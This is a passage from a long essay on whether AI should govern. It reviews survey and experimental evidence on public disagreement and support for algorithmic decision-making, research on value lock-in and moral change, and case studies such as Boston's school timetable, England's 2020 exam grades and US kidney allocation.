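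*The Perils of Voice and the Desire for Stealth Democracy* (Theiss-Morse, 2002) reports that 80 percent of respondents believed Americans widely agreed on the most important problem facing the country. Yet crime, the problem they named most often, got only 6.5 percent of the answers. Two respondents picked at random would therefore have named the same problem at most about one time in 15. Psychologists call this kind of error *false consensus*, the tendency to assume that other people think as we do.

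People who believe that everyone agrees can't attribute political argument to honest disagreement, so they blame special interests. In the survey, 86 percent said that elected officials should stop talking and act, and 60 percent said that compromise is really selling out one's principles. Nearly a third thought government would run better if successful business people made the decisions, and a similar share preferred unelected experts. Almost half chose at least one of the two.

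Theiss-Morse attributes these answers to the respondents' beliefs that ordinary people broadly agree on the nation's goals and that governing is therefore a management problem. Berlin also reasoned that governing would be a management problem if people agreed on goals, but these respondents seem to have thought that people already agreed.

The 6.5 percent figure measures disagreement about priorities, since someone who names education as the top problem may want less crime too. That is enough to produce different weights, but it doesn't show that people reject one another's goals. Theiss-Morse thinks Americans agree on some big goals, such as low crime and good schools, and argue mainly about how to reach them. A defender of technocracy could quote her on this, since experts are supposed to be good at choosing means. But she also says people can legitimately care about the spotted owl and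 the racial makeup of college admissions. Biologists can estimate how much forest the owl needs, but their expertise can't settle how many jobs a logging town should give up to protect it.

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse also point to the months after September 11, 2001. Americans shared an enemy, partisan disputes almost vanished, and approval of Congress rose to about three in four, even though power was moving toward less accountable parts of government. They grant that patriotism explains most of the rise. But a shared goal can leave much unsettled. Within a few years, Americans who all wanted to be safe from terrorism were arguing about wiretaps, detention and the war in Iraq.

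### Whether people want to stay out of politics

The strongest challenge to the stealth thesis is about what people want from politics and doesn't dispute the finding about false consensus. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse think people take part in politics reluctantly, to keep corrupt politicians in check, and would gladly withdraw if they trusted politicians. In *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?*, Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010) suspected the reverse, that people stay away because they think the system is rigged.

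The two theories make opposite predictions. To test them, Neblo and colleagues asked 404 Americans whether they would be more or less interested in getting involved in politics if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, and then if those groups had more. Only 8 percent fit the stealth pattern, in which cleaner politics reduces interest. Sixty-two percent fit the opposite pattern, and the rest gave the same answer both times.

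In a separate survey, 83 percent said they would be at least somewhat interested in a session where citizens discussed policy. Younger people, racial minorities and people with lower incomes were more willing than others, which reverses the usual pattern for voting and campaigning. Since people may exaggerate their public spirit in a survey, the researchers also actually invited people to discuss immigration online with a member of Congress. Sixty-five percent agreed in principle. Of those then assigned to a session, 34 percent turned up, which suggests that roughly 22 percent of everyone invited would have come. Although far below 83 percent, that is a large share for an hour's discussion that also required background reading and four surveys.

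Neblo and colleagues repeated the original stealth questions and added new ones with the opposite slant, such as whether the people and their representatives should have the final say instead of unelected experts. Respondents agreed with the new statements at very high rates, and their answers to the two sets were almost unrelated, so a person who liked government by experts was about as likely as anyone else to insist that the people and their representatives have the final say. The researchers infer that the new questions measure how people think democracy should work, while the old ones measure what they would settle for in place of politicians they consider corrupt.

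This reading is plausible, and it weakens any claim that the public has knowingly chosen technocracy. But it doesn't show that people understand how much they disagree. Someone could look forward to a discussion with her neighbors because she expects them all to agree with her.

### Values across and within countries

Surveys of personal values find a good deal of agreement. Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz compared ratings of values across dozens of countries in 2011 and found more consensus than disagreement. Most of the variation was between people in the same country. Neither critics nor defenders of AI rule can therefore assume that a single nation shares one set of priorities, or that nations are too different to agree on anything. However, these surveys tend to make values look like valence issues, because a respondent can rate both freedom and security as very important without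 deciding how much of one to give up for the other.

The best-known attempt to make people choose is the *Moral Machine*, a website that Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues described in 2018. It showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked whom the car should kill. For example, the car might hit an elderly man if it kept going and a child if it swerved. The site collected nearly 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

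Visitors tended to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers sorted countries into three broad clusters, and the preference for the young was much weaker in one that included many East Asian countries. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. So visitors in different clusters mostly had the same preferences but held them more or less strongly, which in an objective function would be a difference in weights.

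The method has serious faults. Visitors to the site were volunteers, and young men with internet access were heavily overrepresented, so even 40 million decisions can't show what a country thinks. Visitors also had to pick a victim. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) let people say that the car should treat both sides equally, most did so for characteristics such as age and sex. Under the original design, people with that view were counted as preferring to save one side. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving had already ruled out any distinction by age or sex. A carmaker that took its weights from the website would have programmed a preference that many people reject when given the option.

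### Disagreement about facts and about ends

A dispute that looks moral may be about facts. Someone who opposes a tax because she wrongly believes she will have to pay it may share her opponents' ends entirely. Researchers can test for this by giving people the correct facts and seeing whether their views change.

In one experiment, the economists Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva (2015) told Americans how few estates pay the federal estate tax, and support for the tax more than doubled. Much of the opposition had apparently rested on a mistake. The researchers also found that information about inequality made people more worried about it but hardly changed their views on most other policies to reduce it.

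Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin (2019) found a similar result for immigration. In seven experiments, they corrected Americans' exaggerated estimates of the number of immigrants. People revised their estimates but barely changed their attitudes. On the death penalty, Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross (1983) asked Californians to suppose that they were wrong about whether it deters murder. Most supporters said they would support it even if it deterred murder no better than life imprisonment, and most opponents said they would oppose it even if it was the better deterrent.

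These experiments count against the technocratic belief that most conflicts come from misinformation, but they can't show that the remaining disagreement is about ends. A person who learns the true number of immigrants may still have mistaken beliefs about wages or crime, or may doubt the researchers' figures. The estate tax results do show that how much of a disagreement comes from misinformation varies from issue to issue. An AI system that informed people well might end some disputes without ruling on anyone's values, and citizens would then see the remaining disputes more clearly.

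### Surveys on replacing politicians with algorithms

If Hibbing and Theiss-Morse are right that people object more to selfish rulers than to powerful ones, a machine with no salary or donors ought to appeal to the public. Two IE University surveys seem to confirm this. In 2019, a quarter of respondents in eight European countries wanted AI to make important decisions about running their country, according to IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. In 2021, IE University reported that 51 percent of Europeans favored giving parliamentary seats to algorithms.

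The wording probably explains much of the jump from 25 to 51 percent. Pérez-Ortiz's *Will AI replace policymakers?* describes the 2021 question as proposing to reduce the number of members of parliament and give their seats to an algorithm that would use the respondent's data "to maximise your interests". A person could agree because she wanted fewer politicians. The city resident and the farmer could also both agree, each expecting the algorithm to vote for her own hospital plan. A majority could therefore support such an algorithm while disagreeing completely about what it should do.

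The Germans and the Dutch were keener than the average European in 2019 but less keen in 2021, which is another sign that the two questions measured different things. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) puts opposition at 54 percent in Germany and 56 percent in the Netherlands. The national figures are also imprecise. Sharecast News' *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021) reports 2,769 respondents in 11 countries, or about 250 per country, so sampling error alone could move a national result by six points.

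The directors of the IE center that ran the surveys attributed the results to mistrust of politicians and declining belief in democracy. They may be right about Europe, but neither headline figure can show that. Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026) notes that Chinese respondents were even more favorable than Europeans, although surveys in China usually find high trust in the government. But Chinese respondents may not feel free to report distrust, and they may have had a different kind of parliament in mind.

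### Which citizens support AI in government

In *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, König (2023) asked 1,115 people from a German online panel more precise questions. He described six uses of AI, from routine paperwork to making decisions in place of politicians and standing for election. Support was above the midpoint of the scale only for routine paperwork, and it was very low for the last two uses. Respondents had just read about professional tasks that AI can perform, which, if anything, should have made them more favorable.

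König also measured what kind of democracy people wanted. He found no link between technocratic views and support for AI, though one might expect it. Support for AI in high-level politics was higher among people who thought anything that satisfies the public's preferences is acceptable, and lower among those who valued pluralism and the chance to contest decisions. Populists, who believe in a single true will of the people, tended to oppose it.

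König's findings are the best evidence against the idea that people support AI rule because they believe in shared ends. Technocrats and populists both think there is one right course for the country, and neither group was especially drawn to AI. But the findings come from one country, and a correlation can't show why people hold their views. König also cites research by Eri Bertsou in which citizens welcomed experts' help in designing and carrying out policies but not in deciding on them, which is roughly the division of labor that Christiano and Sætra propose.

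### An experiment on the EU budget

Experiments can isolate the effect of the decision maker. In April 2019 Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, whose work König cites, randomly gave each of 572 members of a German online panel one of three accounts of how the European Union divides its budget. In the first, politicians decided. In the second, they chose among proposals from an AI system. In the third, the system decided alone, using all available data to deliver "optimal" results. Everyone saw the same budget chart, then answered questions on a five-point scale. The table shows how the scores for the two AI versions differed from those for politicians alone.

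| Judgment | Politicians choose among AI proposals | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens could influence the decision | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| The process was fair and appropriate | −0.07 (could be chance) | −0.35 |
| The decision would achieve its goals | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.22 |
| The respondent accepts the decision | +0.03 (could be chance) | −0.35 |

Respondents liked an identical budget less when AI had chosen it. They also thought it less likely to achieve its goals, although the researchers had expected AI to do better on that question. Ratings of citizens' influence were low even when EU politicians decided, at 1.9 out of 5. Most of the drop in ratings disappeared when politicians made the final choice, which gives some support to defenders of a division of labor. But people still thought they had less influence when AI had drawn up the options.

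Because Starke and Lünich assigned the accounts at random, they can attribute these differences to how the decision maker was described. Their volunteers were unusually well educated and weren't representative of Germany. They were also judging a scenario years before most people had used a chatbot, so the size of the differences may have changed since.

The experiment also can't explain the penalty. Respondents may have sensed that the machine was settling a political question, since dividing a budget is a dispute about shares, or they may have disliked automated government in general. A researcher could separate these explanations by varying the issue as well as the decision maker, for instance by comparing the budget with the search for side effects of medicines, where nearly everyone has the same goal. If the penalty were just as large for the medicines, disagreement about ends would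 explain little of it.

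## Dissent, law-breaking and moral change under an optimizing government

Surveys record what people want when they answer. A survey of British voters in 1780 would probably have found little objection to the slave trade, yet Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire. Critics of AI rule argue that such moral changes depend on conflict, and often on people who break the law. If they are right, a government very good at preventing conflict might also unintentionally prevent moral progress.

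### How Britain turned against slavery

John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the 1750s. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that he was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. Elizabeth Anderson, the philosopher who criticizes cost-benefit analysis, opens a lecture on moral progress with his case.

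Anderson thinks power biases moral judgment. People who profit from a wrong rarely hear from its victims on equal terms, and they easily mistake their own interests for general principles. Better arguments may not correct them, because they also judge those arguments. In her view, they seldom see their bias until the people they have wronged resist.

HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how the British campaign spread through pamphlets, petitions and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. A backlash against the French Revolution set the campaign back, but activists persisted and enslaved people kept resisting. In late 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans stopped work and rebelled, and Parliament voted for abolition less than two years later.

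Anderson's account includes experiment as well as resistance. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) treats emancipation as a set of "experiments in living". Haiti, Jamaica and the United States each had to work out what free labor meant, and freed people disputed the terms. She argues that such experiments are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected can help design and interpret them.

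One campaign can't show that moral progress always needs conflict. Britain was also industrializing, which gave influence to manufacturing towns with little stake in the plantations, and the petitions might have failed without those towns. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown attributes the campaign's timing to circumstances that the American Revolution created. Resistance alone was not enough. Brown told 80,000 Hours that slaves had rebelled in many civilizations, but that nobody had built a lasting movement against slavery before the British one.

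This history still supports the critics' worry, because a government could easily have prevented a change that needed unusual luck. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that abolition might never have happened. He warns that advanced AI could cause *value lock-in*, a state in which one set of values stays in force because the means of changing it are gone.

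### What civil disobedience is for

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. He had in mind a nearly just society. The protesters argue that the law or policy violates principles the majority shares, and they accept punishment to show that they are sincere.

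A well-designed machine might be able to expose a government's broken promises before anyone breaks the law in protest. If a health ministry had promised every district equal access, a program could compare the promise with the figures and report the violation.

In 1983, when West Germans were blockading bases to stop the deployment of American missiles, Habermas called civil disobedience a litmus test for a democratic constitutional state. He argued that correct procedures can produce unjust laws, so a mature democracy treats principled law-breaking as a normal part of its political culture. He didn't want the state to legalize it, because protesters show how serious they are by risking punishment. A government that made disobedience impossible would remove this test.

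The philosopher Robin Celikates rejects Rawls's requirement that protesters appeal to shared principles, because those principles may themselves be the problem and the protesters may include migrants and others whom the state doesn't count as citizens. A program that audited British policy in 1780 against the principles of the time would have reported no violation in slavery, since the law protected property and treated enslaved people as property.

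### Laws that nobody can break

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term *technological management* for designing products and places so that people can do only what regulators want. Rouvroy's car that won't exceed the speed limit is an example. Brownsword worries that people who can't do wrong also lose the chance to do right for moral reasons, or to refuse to comply on grounds of conscience.

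Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, examines government mandates of this kind, which he calls *impossibility structures*. He gives several reasons why preventing every offense might stop bad laws from changing:

- Protesters sometimes need to break a law to make their point, as opponents of the Vietnam War did when they burned their draft cards.
- Courts often judge a law after somebody has broken it. The Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage after the state had convicted Mildred and Richard Loving of violating it.
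- Trials let the public see a law at work and object, whereas people may not know that the government has removed an option.

Another American case shows that a successful court challenge to a law can depend on an arrest. In 1961 the Supreme Court refused to rule on Connecticut's ban on contraceptives, largely because the state hardly ever enforced it. Estelle Griswold and a doctor then opened a birth control clinic, the police arrested them, and in 1965 the court struck down the ban.

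But people can challenge some laws without breaking them. The Black parents in *Brown v. Board of Education* sued because white schools had turned their children away. A driver whose car wouldn't start could sue in the same way, and a machine that enforced a law constantly would produce more such plaintiffs than Connecticut did. People also notice when a machine stops them from doing what they are used to doing. In the 1970s, federal regulators briefly required that new cars not start unless the driver wore a seat belt, and the outcry led Congress to forbid the requirement. Prevention is harder to contest when people have never had the option, or when they can't tell a government rule from a technical fault.

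Prevention also has large benefits. Rich considers a sensor that would measure a driver's blood alcohol through breath or skin and keep a drunk driver from starting the car. Crashes involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 Americans in 2009. The sensor would prevent many of these deaths and make police checkpoints unnecessary, which critics say can fall most heavily on poor neighborhoods. Rich concludes that perfect prevention is acceptable for strict-liability crimes, which don't depend on what the offender intended, but not for most others (Elon University, *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*). A better dividing line for moral change might be whether anyone seriously thinks the law is unjust. Few people defend drunk driving on principle, but governments can't always tell in advance which laws will later look unjust, as Virginia's did.

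### Protest as disorder

An optimizing government could also suppress protest without opposing its aims, by counting disruption against it. Suppose a city uses a program to grant march permits, and the program lowers a march's score for blocked roads, complaints and expected arrests. A march down the main street at noon would score badly, and the program would offer the organizers a park on Sunday morning instead. Martin Luther King Jr. wrote from jail in Birmingham in 1963 that nonviolent protest tries to create enough tension to force a community to negotiate. The program would mark a march down for the tension it is meant to create.

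Asking the public might not help. In 1961 Gallup found that 57 percent of Americans thought sit-ins and "freedom buses" would hurt Black people's chances of integration in the South. A system that learned from such answers would have advised against both.

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow estimated that nonviolent Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Violent protests had the opposite effect, and he estimates that those of 1968 moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points and probably tipped that year's election.

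To isolate the effect of the violence, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after King's assassination. Rain kept people indoors, and Wasow assumed that it affected the November vote only by preventing riots. That assumption could be wrong, because rain falls on whole regions, and wet regions may have differed from dry ones in other ways. The estimate for nonviolent protests is even less secure, because organizers chose where to hold them. Votes also measure only whether protest had influence, which doesn't establish that it improved people's values.

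Wasow's results partly support the case for a government that prevents disorder, because stopping the riots might have protected nonviolent protesters' gains. But he also found that nonviolent protests shifted news coverage and public opinion most when police or mobs attacked the protesters. A skillful government would avoid giving protesters that advantage. In 1961 and 1962, Laurie Pritchett, the police chief of Albany, Georgia, had hundreds of demonstrators arrested politely and sent to jails in surrounding counties. Cameras recorded little brutality, and the campaign ended without winning its main demands. An optimizer told to minimize both violence and disruption might well arrive at the same method.

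### Grievances met too early

A government that read every complaint could also satisfy people before they organized. This is usually good government, but a movement's first demands are often much smaller than its later ones. When Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began to boycott the city's buses in December 1955, they asked for courteous drivers, some Black drivers and a fairer way of dividing the seats between the races, but not for an end to segregation. The city refused, and within two months lawyers had filed the suit that ended segregated seating. A city government that minimized disruption would have granted the original demands in the first week, and Montgomery might have kept segregated buses for years longer.

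Concessions don't always work this way. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health, accident and old-age insurance partly to draw workers away from the Social Democrats, whose organizations he had banned. But in the 1890 election the party won more votes than any other.

Combining listening with prevention may work better when a government has better information. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported that Chinese censors left much harsh criticism of officials on social media but removed posts that might bring people together in the streets, including posts that supported the government. A state that did this could learn about grievances and remedy some of them while keeping apart the people who shared them.

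### An adviser from 1780

The remaining danger is a system that learns its values from what people currently want. If the British government of 1780 had built an AI adviser from letters, pamphlets and parliamentary debates, much of the evidence about the sugar islands would have come from planters and almost none from the people they enslaved. The adviser's objective function would have given enslaved people's wishes effectively no weight.

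Now suppose that ministers and citizens consult the adviser for decades. Public opinion is measured on a scale from 0, where people accept slavery, to 1, where they reject it completely. Each year, petitions and news of revolts move opinion 5 percent of the remaining distance to 1. The adviser reasons from its record of people's views, and each year it also pulls opinion 10 percent of the way back toward that record. One version of the adviser moves its record 10 percent of the way toward current opinion each year, and the other keeps the record from 1780.

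| Years after 1780 | No adviser | Adviser that updates its record | Adviser that keeps the 1780 record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 25 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.33 |

Neither adviser forbids anyone to argue against slavery. The adviser that updates only delays the change, but the one that doesn't update stops it a third of the way along, where the two opposing influences balance.

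This example is a simplified version of a model by three Google DeepMind researchers, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. They simulated 1,000 people with personal AI assistants, whose values had to keep up with changing social conditions. If conditions change steadily, people lag behind by an amount proportional to

1 + *α*/*λ*,

where *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull and *λ* is the speed at which it updates its record. At their default settings the two are equal, so the assistant doubles the lag. They also describe a "trust trap". A person whose assistant shares her outdated values has no reason to stop using it, because the two of them agree. If institutions also follow public opinion, the delay spreads to them and slows change in the whole society.

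These results depend on the assumptions made by Tomašev and colleagues. They used no data from real users, and their population keeps the same members throughout, though much moral change may happen because young people replace old ones. They also assume that social conditions move in the right direction, but acknowledge that a strong attachment to past values could be protective if society were turning against human rights.

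### Evidence that models and users reinforce each other

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to build something like the adviser from 1780. In *ProgressGym*, they trained language models on historical texts from the 13th century to the 21st, using two models for each century to stand in for the people of that time. They then tested ways of training an AI system on three tasks: keeping up with changing values, predicting later values, and advising simulated people whose next views depended partly on the advice.

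The third task is the closest to lock-in. One method retrained the system on each century's preferences, while two others tried to forecast how preferences would change. With one training technique, the more complex forecasting method scored 39.0, against 36.7 for the retraining method and 36.5 for the simpler forecasting method. With another technique, both forecasting methods damaged the models so badly that they could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. They also report that their models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent, and nearly all the texts were in English.

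The researchers say they assume nothing about the direction of moral progress, but they score a method higher when its values come closer to those of later centuries. By that standard, whatever people later came to believe counts as progress. A critic of slavery writing in 1700 could score well only because the abolitionists eventually won.

A year later, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied how a group of people and an AI system might mislead each other. In their mathematical model, 100 people estimate the same unknown quantity from their own observations. They also consult an AI system that learns from all of them. Each person treats its answer as independent evidence, although it already contains her own earlier opinion, so she counts the same evidence repeatedly. The group becomes certain of a wrong answer if

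(number of people) × (AI's trust in each person) × (each person's trust in the AI) > 1.

A trust of 1 means giving another person's opinion full weight. With 100 people, trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough. The researchers note that people tend to trust opinions less as a group grows, and that fact-checking has the opposite effect.

They also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people discussing four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same kind of model, which summarized their own views back to them. On every topic, their opinions ended up close together near one extreme. This may reflect the behavior of language models more than that of people, since the researchers told each simulated person how far to trust the authority,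 and no new evidence entered the discussion.

In their third study, they measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts were in users' messages, using about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. But when they followed the most active 1 percent of users, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant loss of variety after the updates. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version might attract different tasks, and people who raise fewer moral topics with a chatbot haven't necessarily changed their minds about them.

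Later findings are mixed. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes the long-run effects of such feedback as "genuinely unknown". It says researchers have found that AI can make people's work more alike, but haven't studied what happens when that work trains the next models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites experiments in which AI-only groups lost diversity when revising stories, while groups that included people kept more of it. Designers may also be able to weaken the loop. In a simulation in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), models that had learned to discount recycled reports drifted much less. Such discounting would reduce the double counting, but it wouldn't help if the original reports came from people who all shared a prejudice.

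So the evidence shows that lock-in could happen and suggests how. It doesn't show that AI has yet locked in anyone's values.

### What defenders can answer

A defender of AI rule can propose a system that is uncertain about values and yields when people object. This works only if the system doubts whether people's wishes are right, which is partly what proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition are for. An adviser that was unsure only about what the British public of 1780 wanted would have become more confident in the public's prejudices as it gathered more letters. Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening an assistant's pull whenever its user falls behind changing conditions, and this worked in their simulation. But the assistant has to know how far behind the user is, and therefore where the user's values ought to be.

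A government could also leave room for experiments by letting regions adopt different policies and by setting dates to review its goals. MacAskill favors a world that keeps exploring moral ideas, and he admits that keeping values open requires making some institutions permanent. Thomas Jefferson suggested a form of scheduled revision in 1789, when he wrote that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Anderson's point about who takes part in experiments applies to revision too, since the hundreds of people Jefferson enslaved would have had no vote in it.

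Democracies have also kept injustices in place for long periods. In 1959 Swiss men voted two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and they didn't agree until 1971. If a machine had governed Switzerland on the principle that everyone's interests count equally, women might have gained the vote much sooner. Critics can reply that Swiss women could campaign openly during those 12 years and change men's minds. That is a reason to protect campaigning under any government, but it doesn't show that elected governments are better at recognizing a wrong.

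Dissent can also hinder moral progress. In 1957 white crowds in Little Rock, Arkansas, tried to keep nine Black students out of Central High School, and President Eisenhower sent soldiers to escort the students in. Technology that made the crowds' law-breaking impossible would have served justice better than the soldiers did. A rule that refers only to the method of protest can't both protect the sit-ins and stop every segregationist blockade, because segregationists could also sit peacefully in a doorway. Rules against violence and intimidation can limit the harm from unjust dissent but can't eliminate it.

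The hardest reply for critics to answer is that victims shouldn't have to wait for a movement. An enslaved woman in Jamaica in 1780 would have had to wait more than 50 years for the act that began to free her. If a machine could have persuaded Parliament to free her that year, it would be monstrous to object that the British public had not yet learned that slavery was wrong. Critics should concede this, and can object only to prevention that leaves the wrong in place or to a remedy that silences the people it is meant to help.

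Emancipation shows why the second danger matters. The 1833 act paid £20 million to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. It required most freed adults to work for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" for much of the week. Members of Parliament could believe they had solved the problem. But the apprentices protested and refused to work, campaigners in Britain took up their cause, and the colonies ended the system in 1838, two years before it was due to end for field workers.

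## Whether automating public decisions removes politics from them

People argued a great deal after four of the best-known attempts to automate public decisions. This counts against the depoliticization objection as a prediction, because if automating a decision takes the politics out of it, people should argue about it less afterward. How strongly it counts depends on what they were arguing about and on how many other automated systems nobody argued about.

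### Boston's school timetable

Boston's school buses make several trips each morning, so the city's schools can't all open at the same time. In 2017 the district wanted to let teenagers start later so they could get more sleep, share the good start times fairly, and avoid paying for more buses. It gave the problem to researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Campus Safety's *Boston Public Schools to Change Start Times in 2018* described their task as finding the "mathematically proven best case scenario".

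The district consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, partly through 17 community meetings, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). The schedule released that December would have raised the share of students in grades 7 to 12 who started at 8 a.m. or later from 27 percent to more than 94 percent, the Associated Press (2017) reported. But many elementary schools would have had to open earlier to keep bus costs down, some by more than two hours.

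Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). At a packed meeting, one mother told officials, "Your algorithm does not value our kids." Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan on December 22, about two weeks after announcing it.

The Regulatory Review faults the consultations for not explaining how the changes would affect students' schedules or letting families try out the model. Lindblom would have expected the result, because people could favor more sleep for teenagers in general but learn what they would give up for it only when they saw the new time for their own child's school.

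They also disagreed about whether the plan was fair. The district's analysis found that the changes didn't correlate with race or income, while a statement on the website of QUEST, a parents' group, called the decision "not racially equitable". Both could be right, because changes of equal size could impose unequal burdens. GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017) reports parents' complaint that earlier dismissal would leave them paying for after-school programs. A cashier on a fixed shift would find that harder than a lawyer who can work from home.

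Withdrawing the plan also had losers. Nearly three-quarters of the older students continued to start before 8 a.m., but their timetable had not changed, and their parents received no letter telling them they had lost anything.

As part of the same project, the MIT team also wrote a program to plan bus routes, which met a much quieter response. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the program let the district cut its fleet by 7 percent in the summer of 2017. The district kept using it. This fits König and Wenzelburger's view that algorithms suit clear goals and recurring tasks. But a smaller fleet can also mean longer walks to the bus stop or fewer jobs for drivers, so people may have been quiet because they agreed with the change or because the losses were too scattered to notice.

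### England's exam grades

In 2020 the British government canceled England's school exams because of Covid-19. Universities still needed A-level grades, which largely determine who gets a place. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students in each subject. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, chose the main goal. As the Economics Observatory records, he told Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that the spread of grades followed "a similar profile to that in previous years".

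For most classes, Ofqual's formula used teachers' rankings of their students and ignored the grades the teachers had given. It predicted each school's results in a subject from the school's recent record, adjusted for current students' earlier exam results. It then assigned the predicted grades in rank order. Suppose a school entered 20 students for chemistry and the formula predicted one A* (the top grade) and three As. The student ranked first got the A* and the next three got As, even if their teacher was sure that all four would have earned an A*. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which were usually more generous. This helped private schools, which have more small classes.

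On August 13, students learned their results. The Guardian reported that the formula had lowered 39.1 percent of the 700,000 teacher assessments in England and raised only 2.2 percent. Yet 27.9 percent of entries across England, Wales and Northern Ireland received an A or A*, the highest share ever. By Williamson's standard, the results were if anything too generous, but that did not help students who had just lost their university places. Students protested outside the education department, and some chanted obscenities about the algorithm. Scotland had already abandoned a similar system, and on August 17 Williamson abandoned England's. UKAuthority's *Algorithms bypassed for exam marking in England, Wales and NI* reports that Wales and Northern Ireland did the same.

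Some of the anger was about error, since no formula could predict which student would have done brilliantly in the exam. But better predictions wouldn't have settled whether grades should be comparable from year to year or should reflect what a teacher knew about each student. Comparable grades protect people outside the classroom, such as the next year's applicants, who compete for places with students who deferred. According to TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* (2021), Ofqual later found that teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average than grades in earlier years. Nobody marched for comparable grades, perhaps because no one could identify a place they had lost to grade inflation.

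The protesters won, but Williamson, the minister who had set the goal, largely escaped the consequences. Later that month, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results, though the algorithm had done much of what Williamson had asked. The head of Ofqual resigned and Johnson removed the education department's most senior civil servant, while Williamson kept his job for another year. Attributing the grades to an algorithm had not prevented a dispute, but it allowed politicians to blame the algorithm.

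### Who gets a donated kidney

In the United States, a formula ranks the patients who could receive each kidney from a dead donor. In *Voices in the Code* (2022), the policy researcher David Robinson describes how doctors, patients and officials spent about ten years rewriting it. Under the old formula, time on the waiting list counted heavily, so kidneys that might have worked for decades sometimes went to people with only a few years to live. The committee in charge considered ranking patients mainly by how many years of life a transplant would add.

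If a kidney would add 20 years to the life of a 30-year-old and six years to the life of a 65-year-old, a program that maximized life-years would give it to the younger patient, even if the older one had waited five years longer. At a public forum the committee held in Dallas in 2007, critics objected that maximizing life-years was unfair to older patients. In 2011 the committee suggested matching most kidneys to patients close to the donor's age, and federal civil rights officials warned that this might be illegal age discrimination.

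The formula that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. It offers the best 20 percent of kidneys first to the 20 percent of patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Waiting time still matters most for many other patients, and it is now counted from the day they started dialysis, even if their doctors put them on the list much later. That change helped Black patients, who had tended to join the list late.

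Robinson credits the committee with holding open meetings, publishing simulations of how each proposal would affect different groups, and auditing the results afterward. He also notes that the process was slow and that medical professionals did much of the talking. Even so, this is probably the defenders' best case, because the participants argued about the equivalent of *w* in public and the committee changed it in response.

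But the argument missed a racial adjustment in the equation that laboratories used to estimate kidney function. The equation raised the result for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier than they were, so many qualified for the waiting list later than they should have. The 2014 reform left the adjustment in place. A 65-year-old could see that a formula based on life-years would count against him, but few Black patients could have known that a multiplier in a lab report was delaying them. After doctors and medical students campaigned against the adjustment, the national transplant network banned it in 2022 and then required hospitals to correct the records. By the spring of 2024, more than 14,000 Black patients had received credit for extra waiting time, about two years each on average.

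People can also bypass a formula after agreeing on it. The New York Times reported in 2025 that officials had skipped patients on the waiting lists in nearly a fifth of the previous year's transplants from dead donors, far more often than a few years earlier. Officials often defend such exceptions as a way to avoid wasting organs, and sometimes they may be right. But patients don't normally learn that they were skipped, so they can't object as the critics in Dallas did.

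### Albania's AI minister

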